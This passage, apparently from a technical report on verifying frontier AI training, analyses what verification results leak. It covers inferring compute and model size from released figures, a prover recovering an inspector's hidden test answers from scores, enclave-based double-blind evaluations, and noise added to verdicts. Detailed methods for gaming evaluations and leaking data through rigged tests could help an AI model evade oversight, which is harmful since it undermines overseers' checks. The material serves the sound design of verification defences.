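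The lack of labels makes it harder for the verifier to choose useful samples. According to Cankaya, the verifier can challenge only whole intervals, long enough to contain complete files. If the records it wants make up 0.1% of the traffic, it would need about 1,000 random challenges on average to find one. A public manifest lets it choose the right records directly, and the evaluation environment can check whether the manifest's labels are true. But even a label with four possible values can reveal up to 2 bits, so a million labels could reveal up to 2 million bits. The proportion of records with each label might be enough to show when a company moves its chips from serving customers to training a new model.

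A possible compromise is to keep the labels private and let the verifier ask for a record of a certain type. The evaluation environment would look up that type in the private manifest and pick a record at random. The prover would have to commit to the manifest beforehand. The verifier would still need some samples drawn without regard to labels, since a prover could label a forbidden training run as a file download. The verdict couldn't list the hashes it covers, because they would show the verifier where records of that type are.

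## Inferring compute and model size from verified numbers

A prover can hide its labels and timestamps and still reveal the size of its model through numbers it agreed to release. Compute, parameters, training data and test scores depend on one another in fairly predictable ways, so a rival that receives some of them can estimate the others.

### Two totals that give away a third

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, as in the earlier replay example. Total compute is therefore

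C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation's database of AI models, counting operations in this way is the preferred method whenever the necessary details are public.

Suppose a prover releases a verified total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival can't tell from this whether the model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 63 trillion tokens, or has a trillion parameters and trained on 6.3 trillion. But if another check, perhaps for a rule about training data, confirms that the run used 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the rival can divide the total by six times the token count to get 396 billion parameters, or 379 to 414 billion allowing for rounding. The compute and token figures are those of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. By the rough rule that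 a model has 12 × depth × width² parameters, this range leaves about 1,300 of the architecture sketch's 65,536 combinations of depth and width.

The limits in bits still hold, because the two numbers together can't leak more than the sum of their separate limits. But the prover may have thought it was revealing only its compute and amount of data, not its model size. Allowing a program to reveal certain facts also allows it to reveal anything that follows from them, so the prover has to review the list of permitted facts as a whole.

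The division reveals less about a mixture-of-experts model, because N then counts only the parameters that process each token, which may be a small part of the total. The result also depends on what counts as compute. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers who compare a model with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations must usually count the compute that generated private synthetic data, including any samples they discarded. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model of the same size wrote all the training text and the developer kept one sample in ten, the total would be about 26 operations per parameter for each token kept, with 20 for generation and six for training. A rival that assumed only the six for training would overestimate the parameter count by a factor of 4.3.

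The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the total in the example could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parameter count anywhere from about 280 to 515 billion. A less precise total protects the model's size quite well, but it makes the check less strict for a run close to the limit.

### Chips, days and utilisation

Compute also equals the number of chips, times the length of the run, times each chip's peak speed, times utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. If 16,384 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second run for 80 days, the total is between 3.4 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that learned the number of chips and the dates, for example from attestation reports and commitments, would know the total to within about 25%.

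The same formula works in reverse. If the prover then releases a verified total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the rival can calculate that the chips achieved 34% of their peak speed. This utilisation figure, which few developers publish, shows how efficient the prover's training software is. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. A verifier doing compute accounting may well ask for the real figure, because Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to predict the best achievable utilisation for a given workload.

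### Working backwards from the loss

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and a formula for this relationship is called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, after training over 400 models, and used it to design a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from a chart and found that the published constants fitted it badly, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The law is

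L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below. The rest is the reducible loss, with one term for the size of the model and one for the amount of data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating such laws, still describes the Chinchilla approach as widely used.

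To get from loss to compute, the rival has to assume that the prover spent its compute in the best way. For a fixed budget C, choosing N also fixes D at C/6N. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best choice:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. Combined with C = 6ND, this means that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.51. Both terms then shrink at the same rate:

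L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.178).

Since 1/0.178 is about 5.6, a 1% error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 5.6% in compute.

For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.892, of which only 0.0745 is reducible. Small changes in the loss therefore correspond to large changes in compute. If the constants were exactly right, a released loss of 1.892 would narrow the compute to a range 8% wide. A loss rounded to 1.89 would narrow it to between 3.0 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a loss rounded to 1.9 would narrow it only to between 1.5 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

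The constants are much less reliable than that. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is 40% of the reducible loss. With the other constants unchanged, raising E by 0.03 multiplies the estimated compute by 18, and lowering it as much divides the estimate by almost seven. Errors in the constants probably partly offset one another, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports fits to the Chinchilla data that put E at 1.893 or 1.905, depending on the method. With either value, no amount of compute could achieve a loss of 1.892.

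Those fits used only runs below 10^21 FLOP, and a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is more than 38,000 times larger than any of them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's forecasts became less accurate the further a run's size exceeded those in the fit. A rival with only the public constants can therefore learn very little about compute from a loss.

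### Unknown training methods

A rival with its own large cluster could fit better constants, but it would still need to know how the prover trained its model. Better data lowers the loss for the same compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that it also changes the best balance between N and D. The loss also depends on the test text and the tokenizer, so a rival can't compare two developers' losses unless they use the same text and tokenizer.

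The assumption that the prover split its compute optimally between model size and training tokens may also be wrong. The corrected law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train smaller models on many more because smaller models are cheaper to run. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, the formula underestimates the compute by only 6%. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it underestimates the compute by a factor of 5.5.

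Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, uses compute without necessarily improving the model's predictions of ordinary text. A rival estimating compute from the loss would miss that compute. With distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, the rival would overestimate, because the student performs better than its own training compute would suggest. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count towards the student's total.

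### Benchmark scores as evidence of compute

The verifier is more likely to receive benchmark scores than losses, since treaty rules would probably concern what a model can do. Epoch AI already uses published scores to estimate the compute of models whose developers don't disclose it. It fits a curve of score against compute for models where both are public, then reads off the compute that corresponds to another model's score. To improve the estimates, it combines many benchmarks and may restrict the comparison to models with similarly efficient training methods.

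Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. The score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases, and capability depends on training compute F as

capability = k · ln F + b,

where b is higher for better training methods. They estimated k separately for three families of Llama models, each with the same training recipe, and obtained values from 0.12 to 0.20, with an average of 0.168.

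Inferring compute is difficult for a rival because b keeps changing. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If training methods hadn't improved between the two releases, this difference would imply that GPT-5 used about 500 times as much compute as GPT-4. Allowing for 29 months of progress at the central rate reduces the figure to about seven times.

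The unknown b cancels out when a rival compares two models trained with the same recipe and knows the training compute of one. A rival could therefore use a small model that the prover has already published to estimate the compute of a larger one. But k is still uncertain, so if the larger model used ten times as much compute as the small one, the rival might estimate anything from 7 to 25 times as much.

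Predictions within a single series of models can be very close. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a forecast score of 0.3837 for a model that took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, based on other models in its series. The measured score was 0.3865 ± 0.0015. But changing the architecture altered the compute needed to match GPT-3's scores by a projected factor of 2.5 to 3.5.

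Across many developers, a rival can infer more from a score about the minimum compute than about the actual amount. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given pre-training compute exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A higher score suggests that a model used more compute than this, but a lower score reveals much less, because many models score far below the boundary. The boundary stayed fairly stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics. For newer models, a boundary that varied with compute had only about a fifth less prediction error than a single fixed score for all models.

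More data wouldn't remove this uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a reasoning test, were wide. This was mainly because scores vary between otherwise similar models, which further measurements can't change. Scores also depend on how much compute a model may use while answering. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that two models with equal training compute can perform differently if one has a larger token budget for each task.

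Released scores may reveal more about a model's other abilities than about its compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues that condenses a model's scores on several benchmarks into three numbers and uses them to predict its performance on other tasks. The predictions are more accurate than those based on compute or parameter count. A rival could therefore use verified scores on harmless subjects to estimate how the model would do on a dangerous task that the prover never agreed to discuss.

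### Three digits, one digit or a verdict

The prover can limit what a score reveals by rounding it. The table shows the effect for a model that scores 61.2%. The last column applies to a rival who knows everything about the prover's training methods but not how much compute it used. It uses Ho and colleagues' average k and a benchmark whose slope on their scale is 1.

| What the prover releases | Possible values | Limit (bits) | What a well-informed rival learns about compute |
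|---|---|---|---|
| 61.2% | 1,001 | 10.0 | a band 2.5% wide |
| 61% | 101 | 6.7 | a band 28% wide |
| 60%, to the nearest ten | 11 | 3.5 | a range spanning a factor of 12 |
| "below 70%" | 2 | 1 | an upper limit |

Few rivals would be this well informed. If a rival's knowledge of the prover's methods might be a year out of date, the sixfold uncertainty from algorithmic progress makes the third digit almost useless for estimating compute. The prover should still leave it out, because a rigged test program could use the last two digits, which have 100 possible values, to leak up to 6.6 bits about the architecture.

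For a rule such as "the model must score below 70%", a pass/fail verdict is also more accurate than a rounded score. The predicate can compare the exact score with the limit inside the evaluation environment, while a score reported as 70% to the nearest ten could be anywhere from 65% to 75%. The verdict loses its confidentiality advantage if the verifier may ask about many different limits, because the answers can then narrow down the score, as in the earlier search for the compute figure.

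Rounding also protects less when there are many scores. Ten scores, each rounded to the nearest ten per cent, could together leak up to 35 bits. If all ten depend mainly on one underlying capability, the rounding errors partly average out, and the rival can estimate that capability more precisely than from any single score.

### What outsiders already know

A check leaks nothing if it reveals only what is already public. Meta put the parameter count of Llama 3.1 405B in its name, so the division at the start of this section would leak nothing about that model. When a developer publishes less about a model, the leakage is only how much the check improves on what outsiders could already estimate.

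Such estimates are fairly accurate for the size of a released model. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to very obscure details. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, and larger models store more. Li fitted this relationship on 93 models of known size, then tested it by leaving out each model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 either way. For GPT-5.5, the method gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

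The method tends to underestimate the size of models that often refuse to answer. Its estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for 4.6 to 236 billion for 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its price and speed, though Li considers those estimates uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Suppose a rival knows only that a model has between 10 billion and 10 trillion parameters, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Learning that it has 379 to 414 billion gives the rival about 6.3 bits. If the rival had already used factual questions to narrow the size to within a factor of 3.2 either way, about 1.6 of those bits were public and only 4.7 count as leakage. But for a mixture of experts, factual recall mostly reflects the total number of parameters, while dividing compute by tokens gives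 the number active for each token. A rival would need both figures to estimate what share of the model is active.

Epoch AI assigns each of its public estimates one of three confidence levels, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. The table applies these ranges to a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It starts from the 360 values with two significant figures between 10^24 and 10^28 and treats all values that remain as equally likely.

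| What the rival knows beforehand | Values left | Bits leaked by the two-digit total | Bits leaked by a pass at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the full range | 360 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| within a factor of 31 | 269 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| within a factor of 10 | 181 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| within a factor of 3 | 89 | 6.5 | 0.03 |
| chips and run length, but not utilisation | 24 | 4.6 | 0 |

A well-informed rival learns almost nothing from a pass, but still learns several bits from the exact total, even with a good public estimate. Public estimates are also weakest for models that the prover hasn't released. Outsiders can't ask such a model factual questions, look up its price or compare its benchmark scores, so almost everything they learn about it from a verified number is new.

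## What the developer learns about the inspector's tests

The prover also learns something about a test from its verified score. The verifier's own secrets include its test questions, the thresholds for calling a result suspicious, the rule for choosing which records to examine, and its knowledge of dangerous capabilities. If the questions reach the prover, they can end up in its training data, deliberately or by accident, and later scores then no longer measure what the model can do.

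The questions may also reveal what the verifier fears. The company Scale AI and a US government centre for AI standards developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withholds the questions because models overfit to widely distributed tests. A rival state that obtained all 600 would also learn roughly which processes worry American experts.

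### How the secrets reach the prover

The developer learns the inspector's tests most directly when they run on its own hardware. If an inspector tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service, every question arrives there in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that contracts and promises not to keep logs still require trust, and that questions can enter training data by mistake. It cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

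Verdicts can reveal a hidden threshold, because a developer that knows its own true figure learns from each pass or fail whether the threshold is above or below that figure. If the threshold could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, identifying it takes 6.7 bits of information, so seven verdicts could in principle be enough. This is not a concern for the 10^26 FLOP limit, which is already public.

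The prover also sees which records the verifier challenges, because it has to supply them. A random draw reveals only the size of the sample, but a targeted challenge can expose a source. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies in their layers of verification, and a verifier tipped off by either would want to examine particular records. If those records make up 0.1% of the total, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 26% of the time, so challenging just one reveals little. Three or more would appear by chance in only about one audit in 280, so challenging that many might lead the prover to look for an informant.

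The verifier could hide which records it examines by requesting many more. If it hid 300 records among 30,000, the prover would have to load 100 times as much data into the evaluation environment. This would work only if the prover's own machine in that environment did not reveal which records the predicate opened.

### Recovering hidden answers from scores

Scores can reveal a test's answers even if the organiser keeps those answers secret. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) demonstrated this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants were given 512 medical images, without the correct classes, and had to sort them into three classes. They could submit predictions up to five times a day and receive their log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

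Whitehill chose his predictions without training a model, picking ones for which different sets of correct answers would produce different scores. After 98 rounds he had recovered all 512 answers and ranked fourth out of 848 contestants. Each answer was one of three classes, so the full set contained 512 × log2 3, or about 812 bits, and each score revealed 8.3 bits on average. A pass/fail verdict reveals at most one bit, so recovering the answers from verdicts would have taken at least 812 rounds, which is more than five months at five a day.

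Rounding the scores reduces the leak but does not stop it. Whitehill simulated a harder case, in which the score covered an unknown quarter of 2,048 examples. With scores given to five decimal places, he recovered 93.6% of the answers correctly. With three decimal places he recovered 59.4%, and with one he recovered 38.8%. Random guessing would get 33.3% right.

He fell from his high rank to 225th when Kaggle based the final ranking on a test set four times as large. He concludes that organisers should judge contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

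A prover would usually be in a weaker position than Whitehill, who could see the questions and submit a separate prediction for each. If the questions are hidden too, the prover can't target a particular one, but it can still benefit from trying many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions on a public ranking site and published only the best result. If every version's true score on a 500-question test were 50%, the best of 27 would score about 4.5 percentage points too high on average, assuming independent errors.

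### A score only when it improves

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a way to keep reported scores accurate even when contestants use earlier scores to design later submissions. The organiser sets a step size η. If a new submission beats the contestant's best reported result by more than η, the organiser reports the new result, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the contestant sees the previous best again. With a step of one percentage point, a contestant whose best reported error rate is 40% would still see 40% after a submission with an error rate of 39.4%.

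The guarantee concerns the gap between the reported best error rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. After t submissions on a test of n questions, for any margin ε,

Pr(gap > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen step, the Ladder limits the gap after k submissions to at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, an attacker can push the gap up to the order of √(k/n). On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 therefore makes the gap under ordinary scoring ten times as large, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 13%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring method can guarantee a gap below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if the contestant fixes every submission in advance.

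The proof counts every sequence of replies a contestant could receive, much like the earlier count of transcripts for checks that stop after three failures. The replies can carry at most

(1/η + 2) · log2(4t/η) bits.

With a step of ten percentage points and 1,000 submissions, this is about 183 bits. 1,000 ordinary scores with five decimal places could carry up to 16,600 bits, and even 1,000 pass/fail verdicts could carry 1,000 bits.

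The guarantee is loose in absolute terms. In this example, the organiser would need about 6,600 questions to be 99% sure that the gap stays within 20 points. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. When they simulated an attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers, its error stayed within what chance alone would produce, while Kaggle's method produced strongly inflated results. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

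The Ladder is weaker against a contestant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a government submitted models through ten national companies, the verifier could therefore need ten times as much test data, unless it treated all ten as one contestant.

### Double-blind evaluation

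Limiting the scores achieves little if the developer can read the questions on its own servers. An inspector could avoid this by running the model on its own servers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model to protect a test. Their answer is to put the model and the questions in an enclave that neither side can look into. They use PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and a test proceeds as follows.

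1. One side launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the enclave's attestation. If they need to fit their code together, each can first share a mock version of its model or test, with the same format but invented contents.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The inspector uploads its questions and the code that analyses the answers. Either side may redact parts of its code.
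4. Each side reads what the other has left visible. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both, and shuts down.

A second tool checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, can't send data out of the enclave. The list doesn't limit what the redacted code puts into the result, though. A score stored as an ordinary 64-bit number can hold more than two copies of the 28-bit architecture sketch, so the developer would also need to fix the format of the result.

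In the first pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that covers subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has published 1,200 sample prompts, while the full test has over 24,000. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed before. In the second pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context.

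According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither institute could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves, so they saw much more than a verdict. Seeing the responses reveals little about a model that anyone can already use, but it could reveal a lot about an unreleased one. The enclave's hardware also gives away some information. It had a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that the model's weights take up less space than that.

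*Double Blind Evals* gives no test scores or measurements of leakage. The pilots therefore show that two organisations were willing to trust the arrangement with real secrets, but not how well it would resist an attack. The paper's overhead figure, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post.

The inspectors had to trust Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, and whose services signed and verified the attestation. Some of the software that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source, because each build requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break into an enclave, but the attacks on the memory bus described earlier needed only access to the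 machine. As the cloud operator, Google could presumably also see how long each test ran and how much encrypted data went in, which would give it a rough idea of the number of prompts.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies. A state that wanted to hide the questions in such tests from a rival would need an enclave that the rival's companies didn't host.

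The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried this in a 2024 pilot, using public stand-ins for their secrets, the old language model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software to run evaluations that protect both sides' data.

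### Code that one side wants to read and the other wants to hide

It is hard for the developer and the inspector to agree on which test to run. The developer wants to read the test code in case it secretly extracts information about the model, but the inspector wants to hide the code in case it reveals what the test looks for. There are several ways to resolve this conflict.

| Approach | What the prover can read before the test | When it learns the verifier's secret | Main drawback |
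|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions, public code | all the code | never, if the enclave holds | the method can't be secret |
| Test committed now and revealed later | only a hash | on an agreed date | a bad test runs before anyone can object |
| Single-use test | the code, and perhaps the questions shortly before | at or after the only use | every test needs new questions |
| Later screening of stored records | the program, once the records are fixed | when the screening takes place | violations come to light late |

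Keeping the questions hidden and the code public works well for testing what a model can do. The code can pass only the model's answers to the grader, so a hidden question can't reveal the number of layers unless the model can state it in an answer. The prover still has to limit the result, because the number of correct answers to 24,000 questions has 24,001 possible values, so it can reveal up to 14.6 bits.

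A delayed reveal can also keep the method secret for a time. The verifier commits to the whole test, including its code, before the test runs. On an agreed date, the verifier opens the commitment, and the prover checks that the committed test is the one that ran and that it contained no improper queries. A disclosure log like the one Shiina and colleagues built would let the prover compare the test with what the verifier received.

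Until that date, the prover is running code it hasn't read. Even if the official result is only a pass or fail, the code could send signals through the power line, so the prover would need strong shielding as well. The agreement would also have to count it as a violation if the verifier never opens its commitment, because a verifier with something to hide could otherwise keep it closed.

If each test is used only once, as Whitehill advises, the number of questions needed depends on how precise the scores have to be. A reserve of 24,000 questions makes 48 tests of 500 questions each. If ten developers each submitted four models a year, the reserve would last a little over 14 months. At a score near 50%, each result would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Tests of 125 questions would make the reserve last four times as long but double the margin. New questions also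 have to be as hard as the old ones, or scores from different tests aren't comparable. A developer that has seen 500 used questions can probably guess the topics of the next 500.

Cankaya already plans for later screening with newer software, which suits training records better than test questions. The verifier can safely let the prover read each new program before it runs, because the prover has already committed its records. Keeping those records is expensive, since the weights alone take up 810 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The prover will also know the program before its next training run, so the verifier has to decide whether checking the old records is worth revealing the method.

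## Adding noise to verification results

Rounding and pass/fail verdicts protect the prover by allowing fewer possible answers. The prover could also ask for the evaluation environment to change some of its answers at random, so that the verifier can't be sure what any single answer shows about the run.

Differential privacy is the usual measure of how much protection such noise gives. A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

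Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring inputs differ in one protected item. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing that item can make any output at most 10.5% more likely. A small positive δ permits rare exceptions to this limit. To release a number that one item can change by at most Δ, a program can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. If the noise has an average size of Δ/ε, the program satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

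### What the noise would protect

The definition doesn't specify what counts as one item, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a prover releases its training token count, 1.6 × 10^13, with ε = 1.

| Protected item | Most it can change the total (tokens) | Average noise compared with the total |
|---|---|---|
| one document | 10^5 | 6 parts in a billion |
| one dataset | 10^12 | 6% |
| the whole training run | 10^14 | 6 times the total |

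Most uses of differential privacy protect one person's record or one document. The noise needed to hide a single record or document is far too small to stop a rival from estimating the number of parameters by dividing compute by tokens. The architecture gets no protection at all, because changing one document doesn't change the number of layers. A program that prints the number of layers therefore satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0.

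Proofs of private training also leave some information unprotected. In Confidential-DPproof, the prover and auditor first agree on the training algorithm and its settings, so the auditor already knows much of how the training worked (Shamsabadi, 2024, *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework*).

Protection for one document extends to groups of documents, but it weakens as the group grows because ε increases in proportion to the group's size. If ε is 0.001 for one document, it is 1 for a thousand documents and 1 million for a billion.

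To protect the whole design, the two sides have to treat any two possible training runs as neighbours. No output can then be more than e^ε times as likely under one run as under another, so the chance of guessing a secret in one try rises by at most a factor of e^ε. Min-entropy leakage is therefore at most ε · log2 e, or about 1.44ε bits. The table shows that a number released with this much noise would be useless, but a verdict can still carry some information.

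### Flipping one verdict in ten

The simplest way to add noise to a verdict is randomised response, which survey researchers introduced in 1965 for sensitive questions. The environment works out the true verdict and flips it with probability 0.1. A compliant run then passes 90% of the time and a violating run passes 10% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 9, so ε = ln 9, or about 2.2.

In Shannon's measure, the flips cut the capacity of the verdict from 1 bit to

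1 − 0.1 · log2(1/0.1) − 0.9 · log2(1/0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Min-entropy leakage falls much less, to at most log2(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. A rival guessing whether the run passed is still right 90% of the time.

Repeating the check soon removes most of the remaining doubt. If the verifier asks five times and the environment draws fresh noise each time, the majority answer is right 99.1% of the time. The epsilons add up to 11, and the five answers together leak up to 0.99 bits.

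Flips also slow the ten-question search for a run's total compute, but not by much. At 0.53 bits per answer, the verifier would need about 19 questions to get the same ten bits. The prover could get similar protection by allowing half as many questions, without making any verdict wrong.

### What the flips cost the verifier

Noise does far more damage to soundness. Without noise, a verifier that samples 3,000 checks has a 95% chance of detecting a 0.1% rate of false records, because a single failure is enough. If noise flips 10% of the results, an honest prover fails 300 of the 3,000 checks on average, and a prover with 0.1% false records fails 302.4. The standard deviation is about 16, so the verifier can't tell the two provers apart.

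If p is the probability of a flip and f the share of false records, separating the two averages by three standard deviations takes about

n = 9 · p(1 − p) / ((1 − 2p)² · f²)

checks. An alarm threshold halfway between the averages would then give the wrong answer about 7% of the time in either direction.

| Share of false records | Checks without noise | Checks with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 12,700 |
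| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.27 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 127 million |

With flips, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/f², rather than 1/f without noise. A run of a million steps has too few steps for 1.27 million separate checks, so the verifier would have to repeat some of them with fresh noise, which weakens the protection.

Random flips also let a cheating prover blame any failed check on the noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this a potentially perfect alibi, because revealing the noise to settle the argument would defeat its purpose. They also mention that Alabama sued in 2021 over the inaccuracy that differential privacy introduced into US census figures. Rival governments would presumably be even less willing to accept deliberate errors in verification results.

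### Adding noise once, to the total

The verifier loses much less accuracy if the environment counts the failures first and then adds noise to the total. Biswas and Cormode point out that the error from randomly flipping individual answers grows with the square root of the number of answers, while the error from noise on the total stays constant.

One record can change the number of failures by at most 1, so for ε = 2.2 the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 0.64, compared with 16 for the flips. If the environment raises an alarm when the noisy count exceeds 1.5, an honest prover sets off a false alarm 1.9% of the time. With that threshold, 5,000 checks, about 1/250 as many as the flips require, detect a 0.1% rate of false records with 95% probability.

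But this epsilon only limits what the count reveals about any single record. If a predicate is rigged to fail every record when the model has more than 128 layers, the count is 5,000 for such a model instead of zero, and noise of this size can't hide the difference.

Similar methods can protect the inspector's own data, such as a private sample that it compares with the prover's claims. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, point out that such a verifier can leak information through its messages and its decision to accept or reject. If it sends only random bits, the decision is the only leak. A known method makes that decision private using at most about 1/ε times as many samples, or about ten times as many at ε = 0.1.

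The extra cost can be smaller still. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, study a learner that asks k questions about its data, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It then publishes the results for others to check against their own data. A checker needs a number of samples proportional to

log(k)/τ² + log(k)/(τε),

where τ is the permitted error. The second term is the cost of privacy. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it adds about a tenth, ignoring constant factors.

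### Reusing one draw of noise

Storing the noise prevents the verifier from averaging it away. The environment decides once whether to flip the answer to a question, then gives the same answer whenever the verifier repeats it. Asking five times then reveals no more than asking once, and ε stays at 2.2. However, errors also persist, so one compliant run in ten would be permanently marked as failing.

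The environment also has to recognise a repeated question. If the verifier asks about a limit of 10^26 FLOP and then about 1.0001 × 10^26, the true answers are almost certainly the same, but the environment decides separately whether to flip each one. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can detect whether two programs compute the same predicate. Stored noise therefore works best with a fixed menu of predicates, but a menu already limits leakage to one bit per predicate without any noise.

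### Paying only for alarms

Some checks pass almost every time, and the sparse vector technique uses this to answer many questions with the privacy loss of one. Bell-Clark and colleagues adapted its basic form, AboveThreshold, to hide when a table in memory expands. In an audit system, AboveThreshold would work as follows.

1. The environment adds noise to the alarm threshold once and keeps the result secret.
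2. In each audit, it counts the failed records and adds fresh noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, it reports a pass and waits for the next audit.
4. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and stops.

The noise averages 2/ε in size for the threshold and 4/ε for each count. The total privacy loss for the whole sequence is at most ε, however many audits pass before the alarm. At ε = 2.2, a thousand audits under this scheme have a total privacy loss of at most 2.2, compared with up to 2,200 if each verdict were randomized separately at the same ε.

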